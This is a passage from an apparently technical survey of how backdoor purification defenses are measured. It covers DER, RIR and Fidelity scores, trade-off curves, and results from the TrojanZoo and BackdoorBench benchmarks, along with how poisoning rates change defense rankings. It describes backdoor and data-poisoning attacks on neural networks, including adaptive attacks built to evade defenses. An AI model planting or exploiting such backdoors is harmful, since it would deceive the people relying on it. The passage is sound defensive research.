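A DER is also hard to interpret without the victim's starting ASR. One version of BadNets, which shifts every image to the next class, had an ASR of only 27.81% on Tiny ImageNet. Even a perfect repair would therefore score just 0.639, so FT-SAM's 0.610 is close to the maximum, though it looks mediocre.

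Averaging over attacks also hides how much a defense's performance varies between them. Fine-tuning's mean DER of 0.785 on CIFAR-10 includes a near-perfect 0.988 on WaNet and 0.523 on LF, where the backdoor was almost untouched. A user faces one attack at a time, and the average doesn't show how well the defense works against that attack.

### Scores that penalize a ruined model

BackdoorBench has a counterpart to DER that uses robust accuracy in place of ASR. Wu and colleagues call it the robust improvement rate (RIR):

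$$\text{RIR}=\frac{\max(0,\text{rise in robust accuracy})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{Acc}})+1}{2}$$

A ruined model gains little here, because it rarely recognizes a triggered image either.

The *Fidelity* score takes another approach. It comes from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US government research program on backdoors, and it multiplies where DER adds:

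$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

The first factor is the share of the attack the defense removed, and the second is the share of the accuracy it kept. The table applies both scores to the same four outcomes. The robust accuracies are invented but plausible, and the victim model's starts at 1%.

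| Outcome | Robust accuracy | RIR | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Good repair | 86% | 0.915 | 0.95 |
| Costly repair | 68% | 0.735 | 0.76 |
| Ruined model | 10% | 0.135 | 0.10 |

RIR and Fidelity both penalize the repair that ruins clean accuracy more than DER does. RIR scores the ruined model far below doing nothing. Fidelity still scores it slightly above doing nothing, but both outcomes score too close to zero to count as successes. Fidelity also corrects for a weak starting attack, giving FT-SAM 0.86 on the victim model whose initial attack success rate was 27.81%.

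RIR has its own ceiling. On CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, Wu and colleagues found that ASR and robust accuracy added up to nearly 100% for most pairs of attack and defense, so triggered images that were no longer assigned to the target class were mostly classified correctly. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the sum usually fell short of that. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, but the model's clean accuracy looks like a better explanation, since GTSRB has 43 classes and behaves like CIFAR-10. A clean network of the kind they used gets 98.11% on GTSRB and only 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet. Purification can hardly make a model more accurate on triggered images than it would be on clean ones, so a low RIR on Tiny ImageNet may not be a sign of a weak defense.

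For language models, the TrojAI leaderboard replaces accuracy in the Fidelity formula with the score on MMLU, a broad exam of four-option multiple-choice questions. Random guessing earns about 25%, so a model that scored 60% before mitigation and was reduced to guessing would still keep about 42% of its original score. This makes the formula's second factor a weaker safeguard than it is for images. The leaderboard also tracks accuracy separately, including how mitigation affects it in models that never had a backdoor.

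### Tracing a trade-off curve

All of these scores describe a defense at one strength. To trace a trade-off curve, a researcher runs the defense on fresh copies of one victim at a series of strengths and plots residual ASR against clean accuracy for each run. The curve starts at the untouched victim, where both numbers are high, and if the defense is made strong enough, the curve ends at a model that has lost its clean accuracy.

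One method's trade-off curve dominates another's if, for every point on the second curve, the first has a point that is at least as good on both attack success and clean accuracy and better on one of them. A defender then has no reason to use the second method, however much they value clean accuracy. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much clean accuracy the defender will give up to reduce attack success.

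In this invented example, two defenses are applied to a victim model that has 92% clean accuracy and 98% ASR before purification. Each cell lists clean accuracy, ASR and DER, in that order.

| Strength | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 91%, 30% (0.835) | 90%, 35% (0.805) |
| Medium | 90%, 5% (0.955) | 88%, 8% (0.93) |
| Strong | 85%, 1% (0.95) | 82%, 2% (0.93) |

A dominates B. But if A's published code defaults to "weak" and B's to "medium", a benchmark that runs both at their defaults will report 0.835 for A and 0.93 for B. Readers will choose B, the worse method, and the table won't show that the gap comes from the default settings.

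The best setting can also depend on the attack. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) plots accuracy and ASR across values of $\mu$, which trades one against the other, and the optimal $\mu$ differs between attacks. FT-SAM seems less sensitive to its setting. Zhu and colleagues varied its strength $\rho$ from 1 to 8 against four attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that a wide range worked, although small values left some of the harder backdoors partly in place. Their main experiments on the same type of network still use $\rho=2$ for CIFAR-10 but $\rho=8$ for Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB.

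Wu and colleagues plot clean accuracy against ASR, with each dot representing a different pair of attack and defense at a single setting. The charts show how results vary across methods, but not how a given method's results would change if it were made stronger or weaker.

Some papers omit one of the two numbers. In Abad and colleagues' survey, about 65% of defenses at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported ASR, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. The survey includes methods that only detect backdoors, for which accuracy after repair does not apply, so the figures overstate how often purification papers leave a number out.

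Pang and colleagues use the area under an ASR-CAD curve to compare attacks, with no defense applied. They vary the share of triggered images in the training data, keep the attacker's accuracy loss within 3%, and record how ASR rises as accuracy falls. A smaller area means that the attacker gains a lot of ASR for a small loss of accuracy. IMC, the attack that tunes trigger and weights together, had the smallest area. Before measuring the area, they rescale each attack's ASR and accuracy loss to run from 0 to 1. This preserves the curve's shape but not its height, so the area doesn't show which attack succeeds most often.

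### Choosing a point on the curve

A results table usually needs one point per defense. Sweeping each method's settings and choosing the point with the same selection rule for all of them is fairer than running every method at its defaults.

For each method, Song and colleagues choose the setting with the highest clean accuracy among those that bring ASR to 10% or less. They vary the length of training for fine-tuning, NAD and D3; the pruning setting for fine-pruning and ANP; and the number of rounds for I-BAU. They note that the methods have no common scale of strength, so matching them by outcome makes more sense than matching them by setting.

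Under this rule, some methods have no result. Fine-tuning and NAD never got ASR down to 10% against Input-Aware on any of the three datasets tested, and Song and colleagues record these cases as "not qualified", which is more honest than reporting the best failed result. However, the strict limit can make a method look more reliable than it was. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning qualified in two of three repetitions, and the published ASR of 9.83% is the average of those two, leaving out the one that failed. The rule also sets no minimum accuracy, so NAD qualified against BadNets on CIFAR-100 despite losing 8.98 points. Overall accuracy can itself be misleading, since some of the selected models had lost 25 points or more on a single class.

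The opposite rule is to fix the allowed accuracy loss and measure how low ASR can go. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) planted a backdoor that can send an image to any of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes. They tested four defenses with 1% of the clean training data, about 12,800 images, and halted any defense that lowered clean accuracy by more than 2 points.

Within that limit, the defenses did little to lower ASR. With 2,000 poisoned images, 0.16% of the training set, ASR started at 80.1%, and fine-tuning, fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and NAD reduced it to between 70.1% and 73.9%. With 8,000 poisoned images, ASR started at 95.7%, and no defense lowered it by more than 0.4 percentage points.

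The effect of the 2-point limit on accuracy loss varies by defense. For fine-tuning, Schneider and colleagues report that the backdoor weakens roughly in proportion to the accuracy the defender gives up. This shows that removing the backdoor requires a large loss of accuracy, which is a narrower claim than that the backdoor survives however much accuracy is lost. The fine-pruning result is even weaker evidence. The usual pruning rate broke the limit, so they cut it to 0.1% of the last convolutional layer. That layer has 512 filters in a standard ResNet-18, the network they used, so 0.1% is less than one filter, and the test was probably close to fine-tuning alone. Neural Cleanse reduces accuracy only slightly, so a looser limit would not have helped it much.

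The shape of the curve determines how much the rule matters. Wu and Wang's ANP runs against Blended had a sharp bend, where ASR fell steeply and accuracy barely changed, so a limit of 10% ASR and a limit of a 2-point loss of accuracy lead to nearly the same model. When the curve is a straight line, as it is for fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, the chosen limit largely determines how good the defense looks.

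Both rules require the ASR, which a defender can't measure without the trigger. Song and colleagues' rule therefore works only for researchers who planted the backdoor. The accuracy-limit rule is still partly usable, because a defender can apply the limit without knowing the trigger, as in fine-pruning.

Tuning a defense without measuring ASR can lower clean accuracy. BackdoorBench chooses ANP's pruning threshold using ASR on the test set. Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that never uses ASR and measured how much accuracy models with no working backdoor lost after ANP. The loss rose from 2.49 points to 6.44 with the BadNets training recipe, and from 1.78 to 6.79 with WaNet's. A benchmark that uses the trigger to tune a defense therefore understates the accuracy loss for real users, who don't have the trigger.

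Two recent purification papers examine a range of repaired models, though neither solves this problem completely. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) builds a path through weight space, starting at the backdoored model, and tracks ASR and clean performance along it. The ideal model on the path has a high loss on poisoned inputs and a low loss on clean ones. A defender can measure only the clean loss, so the method picks the model at a preset position on the path and repeats the whole procedure three times.

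*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) chooses its settings from clean data alone. Its main strength setting is an angle, 50 degrees by default. Between 30 and 70 degrees, ASR stayed at 0% and CIDEr, a score for image caption quality, changed by less than 2 points. A defender therefore has little need to tune the angle precisely within that range, but these results don't show where the method starts to fail in either direction. The range that works may also depend on the attacker. Against attacks designed with knowledge of the defense, the paper recommends a lower angle, chosen while monitoring performance on clean data, and 20 degrees was enough for every adaptive attack it tested.

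## What the toolkit grids found: TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench

A paper that introduces a purification method usually tests it against a handful of attacks, with settings its authors chose. TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench are open-source toolkits that allow a broader comparison. Their developers ran a set of attacks against a set of defenses under one protocol, producing a grid with a row for each attack, a column for each defense, and each pairing's results in the corresponding cell.

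### What a shared protocol fixes

Pang and colleagues built TrojanZoo partly because published results were hard to compare. For example, the papers that introduced the Trojan attack and Latent Backdoor differed in the shape, size and transparency of their triggers, and in the datasets and networks they used. If a defense stopped one attack but failed against the other, any of those differences might have been the reason.

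Seemingly minor details can also greatly affect an attack's strength. Pang and colleagues tried three ways of mixing triggered and clean images while training BadNets models. Shuffling the triggered images into the dataset gave an ASR of 59.3%. Putting each triggered image in the same training batch as its clean original raised this to 72.4%. Computing a separate loss for the triggered images and weighting it by 0.01 gave only 21.6%. All three are BadNets attacks, but a defense tested on the last model would have very little backdoor behavior to remove.

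In a grid, every defense faces the same implementation of an attack, so differences in implementation cannot give one defense an advantage over another. But a weak implementation makes every defense tested against it look better than it should.

### TrojanZoo: two purification methods, eight attacks

TrojanZoo contains 8 attacks and 14 defenses, but most of the defenses are not purification methods. Only fine-pruning and adversarial retraining change the model itself. Of the other twelve, three alter each input before it reaches the model, four try to detect triggered inputs, and five inspect a model for signs of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse is one of those five, and the comparison leaves out its repair step.

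Adversarial retraining applies ordinary adversarial training, described earlier, to the suspect model. It trains the model to resist changes of at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel.

Pang and colleagues made ten backdoored models for each attack in each setting and tested each model on 100 images, with and without the trigger. The table gives their averages for CIFAR-10, with the drops in ASR converted to residual ASR. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, from a starting accuracy of about 95%.

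| Attack | ASR before | ASR after fine-pruning | Accuracy change | ASR after adversarial retraining | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.3% | 10.4% | −0.2 | 10.1% | −11.1 |
| Trojan | 99.9% | 13.4% | 0.0 | 10.3% | −10.4 |
| Reflection (trigger resembles a reflection in glass) | 99.8% | 10.7% | 0.0 | 10.0% | −10.4 |
| Targeted Backdoor (trigger in a random position) | 96.7% | 58.7% | 0.0 | 10.5% | −10.4 |
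| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 72.4% | −0.2 | 9.9% | −10.9 |
| ABE (hides the trigger's effect on internal features) | 95.3% | 10.8% | +0.3 | 10.0% | −10.5 |
| IMC | 100.0% | 73.1% | −0.4 | 10.3% | −11.4 |

Fine-pruning cut ASR by 82.9 points against BadNets but by only 26.9 against IMC. Adversarial retraining cut ASR by more than 80 points against both attacks, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points.

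The residual ASRs after adversarial retraining are all within about half a point of 10%. A model with no backdoor would score 10% on ten classes if the test included images from the target class. Other results in the same study suggest that it did, since attacks that failed outright scored about 10% on ten-class datasets and one that failed on CIFAR-100 scored 1%. If so, adversarial retraining removed these backdoors almost completely, and so did fine-pruning in the BadNets, Reflection and ABE rows. The eighth attack, which adds a separate module to the network, doesn't fit this explanation because its ASR fell by 100 points under both defenses.

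The accuracy loss from adversarial retraining had little to do with the backdoor. When Pang and colleagues applied it to a clean model, accuracy fell by 11.1 points, the same as for the BadNets model. Fine-pruning lowered the clean model's accuracy by only 0.1 points. For someone who thinks a downloaded model is probably clean, 11 points is a large loss to accept as a precaution. Adversarial retraining also took about 4.7 hours per model, compared with 35 minutes for fine-pruning.

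Pang and colleagues attribute fine-pruning's two worst results, against Latent Backdoor and IMC, to the fact that these attacks optimize over all neurons. The Trojan attack instead ties its trigger to selected neurons, which pruning can remove. They describe fine-pruning as robust against most attacks except these two, but their results contain a third exception, since the trigger in a random position still worked 58.7% of the time.

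Latent Backdoor and IMC also held up best under plain fine-tuning of every layer, which left Latent Backdoor at 95.3% ASR but BadNets at 30.4%. It cut the Trojan attack from 91.5% to 27.1% and Reflection from 79.2% to 12.4%. Retraining only the classifier on top, which takes less compute, lowered ASR by at most 2.2 points across the five attacks tested, so a user who adapts a downloaded model this way should expect any backdoor to survive.

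Before defense, BadNets has an attack success rate of 93.3% in the defense table and 72.4% in the fine-tuning test, probably because the triggers differ. The lower figure matches the result for a 3-by-3-pixel patch that is 80% transparent, while an opaque patch of that size reached 94.5% in another test in the study. Comparing the two BadNets results therefore can't show whether fine-pruning works better than fine-tuning.

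None of the attackers in the table prepared for the defense they faced. In a separate experiment, Pang and colleagues adapted IMC to four defenses, including adversarial retraining. To counter adversarial retraining, the attacker ran adversarial training while planting the backdoor, so the model was already robust to small changes and still had a working trigger. Adversarial retraining then had limited effect on the backdoor. The adapted attack did better than ordinary IMC against all four defenses, so the 10.3% in the table applies only to an attacker who doesn't expect adversarial retraining.

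### BackdoorBench: the grid and its pipeline

BackdoorBench covers more purification methods and many more combinations. In the first version, from 2022, Wu and colleagues used eight attacks, nine defenses, five poisoning rates, four datasets and five network architectures. They describe the result as 8,000 attack-defense pairs, which they count as

$$8 \times (9+1) \times 5 \times 4 \times 5 = 8{,}000$$

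The extra 1 stands for running the attack with no defense, so 800 of the 8,000 are undefended baselines. Five of the nine defenses (fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse and ANP) start from a trained model, while the other four need the poisoned training data.

The expanded study has 12 attacks, 16 defenses, five poisoning rates, four datasets and four architectures. A complete grid would have 15,360 cells, not counting undefended runs, but Wu and colleagues report 11,492, about three quarters of that. ANP and two other pruning methods cannot run on two of the four architectures, which lack the batch normalization layers these methods rely on. That could account for 1,440 of the 3,868 missing cells. Comparing defenses by their average scores across the grid is fair only if they ran in the same cells.

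A run passes through the toolkit in stages:

1. The user picks a dataset, an architecture, an attack and a poisoning rate.
2. If the attacker controls only the data, the program selects the images to poison, adds the trigger, changes the labels if the attack calls for it, and trains a model on the result. If the attacker controls training too, the program learns the trigger and the weights together.
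3. The defense receives either the poisoned dataset or the finished model with a small set of clean images.
4. The program measures clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy, and calculates DER and RIR from them.

The clean set is usually 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that is 2,500 images, which gives 250 per class on CIFAR-10 but only 25 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet it is 5,000 images, also 25 per class.

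The results appear on a public leaderboard. An accompanying model zoo lets users download the poisoned data and the trained model for a chosen combination of dataset, architecture, attack, defense and poisoning rate. Researchers can therefore test a new defense on the same victim models used to test earlier defenses, without reproducing each attack. This is probably the toolkit's most useful feature, because it is easy to introduce differences between victim models by accident.

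Wu and colleagues trained the shared 2022 victim models from scratch, without extras such as data augmentation, to isolate the effects of attack and defense. They acknowledge that this left some models with low clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 reached 93.90% but EfficientNet-B3 only 64.69%. A defense that trains an under-trained model a little further may raise its accuracy for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

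### The DER heat map

Wu and colleagues summarize the expanded grid in four heat maps, one per dataset, showing DER scores by attack and defense. Together, the maps cover one architecture (PreAct-ResNet18) and one poisoning rate (5%), so they have at most 768 cells, or less than 7% of the evaluations. The best-known findings from BackdoorBench come from this subset.

BadNets is easy to remove, and most defenses get a high DER against it on every dataset. A weak starting attack cannot explain these scores, since a low initial ASR would limit how high DER could go. Removing BadNets is therefore weak evidence that a new defense works, and a paper that tests mainly on small fixed patches has used an easy test.

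Blended, which is just as old, is much harder to defend against. Its DER stays low under most defenses on all four datasets. Wu and colleagues wrote "all defenses" in a January 2024 draft and "most" in the later version. The later wording is safer, because Wu and Wang removed Blended with ANP, and Zhu and colleagues did so with FT-SAM, both with little loss of accuracy. In the draft, Wu and colleagues suggest that Blended may work well partly because it uses one fixed pattern, which also makes it less stealthy. That can't be the whole reason, since BadNets also uses a fixed pattern. Blended spreads its pattern over the whole image, which may matter more.

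The draft also highlights a problem with ANP, which scored well on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB but had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet. The later version reports a large decline on Tiny ImageNet for most defenses, so the problem is not limited to ANP. Wu and colleagues conclude that future studies need larger datasets.

The heat map doesn't show why the scores fall. A shortage of clean images per class could contribute, but CIFAR-100 allows the same 25 per class and did not show the same decline. DER also falls both when a defense lowers clean accuracy and when it leaves backdoors working, so a low score doesn't identify which problem needs fixing, and the two need different remedies. In the Tiny ImageNet tests described earlier, ANP lowered accuracy too much when defending against WaNet, while I-BAU left many backdoors working.

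Across four datasets, the sum of ASR and robust accuracy falls further short of 100% as the number of classes increases. Wu and colleagues rank the datasets from smallest shortfall to largest as CIFAR-10, GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

Clean accuracy also explains most of this ranking, but it predicts the wrong order for the first two datasets. The clean network scores 98.11% on GTSRB and 93.65% on CIFAR-10, so GTSRB should have the smaller shortfall. The number of classes may therefore have its own effect. Comparing architectures on Tiny ImageNet could help separate the two explanations, because the number of classes stays at 200 while clean accuracy ranges from 44.94% for VGG19-BN to 76.98% for ViT-B/16. If clean accuracy is the main cause, ViT-B/16 should recover far more triggered images.

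The 2022 results varied by network, so the heat map may not hold for other networks. Under the same training procedure, BadNets, SSBA, WaNet and the label-consistent attack all failed to plant a working backdoor in EfficientNet-B3, so a low ASR for these attacks on that network isn't evidence that a defense worked. Most defenses except ANP failed on PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19, but on MobileNetV3-Large, Wu and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning lowered ASR effectively and called it the optimal defense. Someone who chose a defense for a MobileNet from the PreAct-ResNet18 results would have passed over fine-tuning.

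### How much a single cell can support

BackdoorBench covers many settings but repeats few of them, so a leaderboard cell generally rests on one victim model. Wu and colleagues note that attack performance often fluctuates widely between repeated runs, because each run poisons a different random selection of images. In 2022 they repeated their tests of different poisoning rates several times and found that the curves kept a similar trend. This is good evidence for broad patterns, such as Blended being harder to remove than BadNets, but much weaker evidence for ranking two defenses that differ by a few points in one cell. The model zoo doesn't solve this, because papers that download the same victim are all testing a single model.

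TrojanZoo tests ten models per setting, which shows whether a difference between results exceeds the variation between models. Fine-pruning reduces attack success by 82.9 points on BadNets (standard deviation 1.8) and by 26.9 points on IMC (standard deviation 4.6), a gap far too large to be chance. Adversarial retraining's reduction of 83.2 points on BadNets (standard deviation 2.2) is indistinguishable from fine-pruning's.

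Each BackdoorBench cell also tests a defense at only one strength setting. When Wu and colleagues varied the settings on CIFAR-10, ASR and clean accuracy changed a great deal for the pruning methods, including ANP, but little for I-BAU. A poor result for ANP may therefore come from a poor choice of settings. The toolkit also finishes the attack before the defense begins, so the attacker in a standard run doesn't respond to the defense.

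In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) used BackdoorBench's code to test 16 methods in 288 attack scenarios. All the methods are meant for a defender with a finished model and at most a few clean images. For most methods, they tried 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class, with ten random draws at each size. They ran 122,236 experiments, ten times BackdoorBench's total, but the extra runs mostly vary the defender's data within the same attack scenarios, so they don't show how much results would change if the attacker retrained each victim model.

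To compare datasets fairly, Dunnett and colleagues divide the robust accuracy that is still missing after the defense by the model's original clean accuracy:

$$\text{RDR}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{before}}-\text{Robust accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

A score of zero means that the model now classifies triggered images as accurately as it classified clean ones before. The measure therefore doesn't penalize a defense on Tiny ImageNet for mistakes the network made anyway. Many methods still recovered poorly on this measure, so low clean accuracy is not the only reason triggered images are misclassified.

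Dunnett and colleagues conclude that progress over the 2018 methods is smaller than most papers claim. No pruning method improved on the median results of fine-pruning, which dates from 2018. ANP consistently did better than AWN and RNP, two later methods meant to improve on it. Among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU beat plain fine-tuning on both median ASR and recovery of the true class, but both lost more clean accuracy.

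That conclusion is persuasive for the methods that failed to beat the old ones at their published settings. The case for FT-SAM and SAU is harder to judge. Plain fine-tuning at a higher learning rate can also lower both ASR and accuracy, as in Wu and Wang's experiment, and a grid with one setting per method can't show whether a method is better or just applied more aggressively. Medians also hide the bad cases. Fine-pruning's median ASR was low, but the backdoor survived in a long tail of scenarios, and a user with one suspect model could be in that tail.

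### The toolkits today

The journal version of BackdoorBench, published by Wu and colleagues in August 2025, lists 20 attacks and 32 defenses, up from 16 and 27 in the January 2024 draft, but the number of evaluated pairs is still 11,492. A method can therefore be in the toolkit without appearing in the published grid. Readers can check the leaderboard to see whether it has been compared with the rest.

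TrojanZoo is still a toolkit for image classification. Its maintainers updated the code after the 2022 paper, since the repository now requires Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0, a 2023 release. Pang and colleagues planned to extend the toolkit to other kinds of data and expected its modular design to make additions easy, but Yu (2024) describes it as difficult to extend beyond images.

Newer kinds of model mostly have their own toolkits. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers diffusion models, which generate images, and *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers language models.

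## How poisoning rate and attack type reorder the rankings

Each cell in a benchmark grid describes one attack at one poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues found that published tests most often use rates of 1% and 5%. A defense that works at one rate can fail at another, and two defenses can swap ranks when the attack changes. Some of these reversals reflect how the defenses behave, while others come from attacks that never worked or from averages over different sets of attacks.

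### More poison can make a backdoor easier to remove

Wu and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet18 victim models on CIFAR-10 at five poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10%, and plotted the ASR after each defense. ASR usually rose with the poisoning rate, both without a defense and with defenses that search the training data for poisoned examples. These defenses can miss more poisoned examples when there are more to find.

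With fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse, by contrast, residual ASR rose up to a medium poisoning rate and then fell. All four methods train the backdoored model on clean images, and Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to how well the model already fits those images. Before the defense began, the model classified 99% of them correctly at 5% poisoning but only 92% at 10%, so fine-tuning had more to correct at 10% and changed neuron activity much more. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning hardly changes a network whose loss on clean images is already near its minimum.

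ANP and ABL can also do better at higher poisoning rates. Against SIG, ANP pruned 328 neurons at 5% poisoning and 466 at 10%. Triggered images still clustered in the pruned network's features at 5%, but not at 10%. Against the label-consistent attack, none of the 500 training images that ABL picked out for unlearning were poisoned at the 5% rate, while all 500 were at 10%. Choosing 500 images at random at the 5% rate would have caught about 25 poisoned ones, so ABL did worse than chance at that rate.

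However, SIG and the label-consistent attack are clean-label attacks, and the target class makes up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10's training set. At a 10% poisoning rate, the attacker therefore has to put the trigger on every image in that class, leaving no clean examples of it for training. Xu and colleagues found that models poisoned with SIG at this rate averaged 84.58% clean accuracy, while models trained the same way with almost no poison averaged 93.83%. The gap of about 9 points is roughly what a ten-class model would lose by getting one whole class wrong.

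The fall from 99% to 92% on the fine-tuning images is also close to what losing one class would cause. Wu and colleagues' explanation may therefore apply mainly to clean-label attacks that have poisoned every image in the target class. The ANP and ABL examples certainly involve such attacks, so they are little evidence of what happens when a dirty-label attacker doubles the number of poisoned images.

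### Fine-tuning at low poisoning rates

In 2023, *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* found that fine-tuning could work at high poisoning rates and fail at low ones. The study attacked ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, then compared ordinary fine-tuning with linear probing, which retrains only the final classifier. At rates of 10% and above, both methods worked against BadNets, Blended and SSBA. Linear probing brought ASR below 5%, lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points, and beat fine-tuning on both measures.

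The order reversed at low poisoning rates, where fine-tuning helped a little and linear probing did nothing. The table gives ASR at the two lowest rates, along with two variants built to investigate the reversal.

| Attack and rate | No defense | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | FT-init | FE-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 1% | 100% | 100% | 99.83% | 16.72% | 3.18% |
| BadNets, 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.07% | 79.32% | 7.41% |
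| Blended, 1% | 98.12% | 98.98% | 82.36% | 61.23% | 8.50% |
| Blended, 0.5% | 92.46% | 93.72% | 75.99% | 49.80% | 6.48% |
| SSBA, 1% | 79.54% | 82.39% | 30.16% | 21.04% | 5.58% |
| SSBA, 0.5% | 50.20% | 51.67% | 12.69% | 6.69% | 2.50% |
| Label-consistent, 1% | 99.16% | 99.98% | 94.83% | 89.86% | 64.97% |
| Label-consistent, 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.96% | 96.16% | 22.22% |
| Average clean accuracy | 94.68% | 94.35% | 92.61% | 93.64% | 91.81% |

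They explain this by the features that the network computes before the final classifier, which they plotted in two dimensions for models backdoored with the Blended attack. At 10% poisoning, triggered images formed a separate group from clean images of the target class. At 1%, the two were mixed together. A new classifier can learn to treat the two kinds of image differently when their features are separate, but not when they look alike.

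The two variants test this idea. Both give the final classifier random weights, but FT-init then fine-tunes the whole network, while FE-tuning freezes the classifier so that only the features can change. FE-tuning lowered average ASR to 15.11%, compared with 52.60% for FT-init and 74.36% for ordinary fine-tuning. These results are better evidence than the plots, since showing high-dimensional features in two dimensions can mislead. But FE-tuning reduced clean accuracy by nearly 3 points, and the label-consistent backdoor still worked most of the time at a 1% poisoning rate.

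FST, which came out of these tests, tries to shift features in the same way while losing less clean accuracy. Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, with no rate above 5%, it left an average ASR of 0.52% and a worst case of 3.07%, with clean accuracy averaging 93.07%. One of the 19 was Adaptive-Blend at a 0.3% rate, an attack that deliberately keeps triggered and clean features mixed. FST reduced its ASR from 83.03% to 1.37%. The researchers treat this as an adaptive attack on FST, but Adaptive-Blend was designed to evade defenses that look for separate groups of features. An attacker who knew about FST might instead prepare for the classifier's weights to change.

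Later results support the finding about low rates more than the one about high rates. Xu and colleagues planted BadNets backdoors in ResNet-18 networks at poisoning rates of 1% and 10%, three times each, and ran four defenses on every backdoored network. The defenses removed the backdoor less often at 1%, where only the strongest fine-pruning setting succeeded all three times.

A high poisoning rate doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will work, though. Zhu and colleagues' Blended victim model, described earlier, was poisoned at 10% and still had an ASR of 82.22% after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning usually failed against this attack at that rate. Both teams used PreAct-ResNet18, whereas the FST experiments used ResNet-18, so the network or the fine-tuning settings may matter as much as the rate.

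### Averages that hide reversals

The rankings in the FST experiments also changed with the poisoning rate. Against SIG at 5% poisoning, a simplified version of FT-SAM left an ASR of 1.96%, and I-BAU left 84.97%. At 1% they were almost level, at 17.27% and 18.33%. At 0.5%, FT-SAM left 61.93% and I-BAU 37.80%, both too high to be acceptable in practice. A benchmark run only at 5% would therefore rank the two defenses in the opposite order from one run only at 0.5%. Some of the movement may be variation between runs, since I-BAU's ASR falls and then rises again as the rate drops.

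ANP had the lowest average ASR of the existing methods, 7.90%. Most of that average comes from one failure, an ASR of 98.17% against the label-consistent attack at a 0.5% poisoning rate. Without it, the average would be 2.89%. Neither average shows that ANP usually repairs the model but occasionally leaves a backdoor that still works almost every time.

I-BAU's published average ASR on CIFAR-10 is wrong. The paper prints 54.46%, but the 19 results above it average 21.35%, slightly better than FT-SAM's 22.09%. The printed standard deviation of 143.15 is impossible for numbers between 0 and 100, so a decimal point probably went missing in the calculation. The error inflates the paper's claim that FST beats I-BAU by 32.16 points of ASR, averaged over CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. With the corrected CIFAR-10 average, the lead is about 15.6 points.

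Another reversal appears in Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, which are averaged over attacks and network architectures, with each defense run at its default settings.

| Poisoning rate | I-BAU: ASR | I-BAU: clean accuracy | NAD: ASR | NAD: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.6% | 39.6% | 0.6% | 68.3% |
| 0.5% | 24.6% | 39.4% | 32.0% | 65.1% |
| 1% | 24.6% | 40.2% | 33.2% | 64.5% |
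| 5% | 25.9% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 61.8% |
| 20% | 26.2% | 38.2% | 25.0% | 62.1% |

I-BAU has a lower ASR than NAD at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, but a higher one at 5% and 20%. I-BAU's models classify about 40% of clean images correctly at every rate, even with no attack, while NAD's classify more than 60% correctly. When defenses are applied to the same victim models, DER ranks them by clean accuracy minus residual ASR. That difference is 33.1 points for NAD and 14.8 for I-BAU at 0.5%, and 41.3 and 12.7 at 5%. NAD therefore ranks higher at both rates, even though its ASR is higher at 0.5%.

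The reversal in ASR may come from a change in which attacks are averaged, rather than from the poisoning rate itself. One of the five attacks is Narcissus, a clean-label attack that can only poison images in the target class. On CIFAR-100 a class is 1% of the training set, so the averages include Narcissus at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1% but not at 5% and 20%. NAD's average ASR drops between 1% and 5%, when this difficult attack is no longer included.

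A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose that at 0.5% NAD did as well against the other four attacks as it did at 5%, leaving an average ASR of 20.5%, and had no effect on Narcissus, whose undefended ASR averages about 69%. If all five attacks count equally, NAD's average would be

$$\frac{4\times 20.5+69}{5}\approx 30.2\%$$

That is close to the published 32.0% and still above I-BAU's 24.6%. Changing the set of attacks could therefore produce the whole reversal. A fair comparison between rates would use only the attacks run at every rate.

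### The same defenses against different attacks

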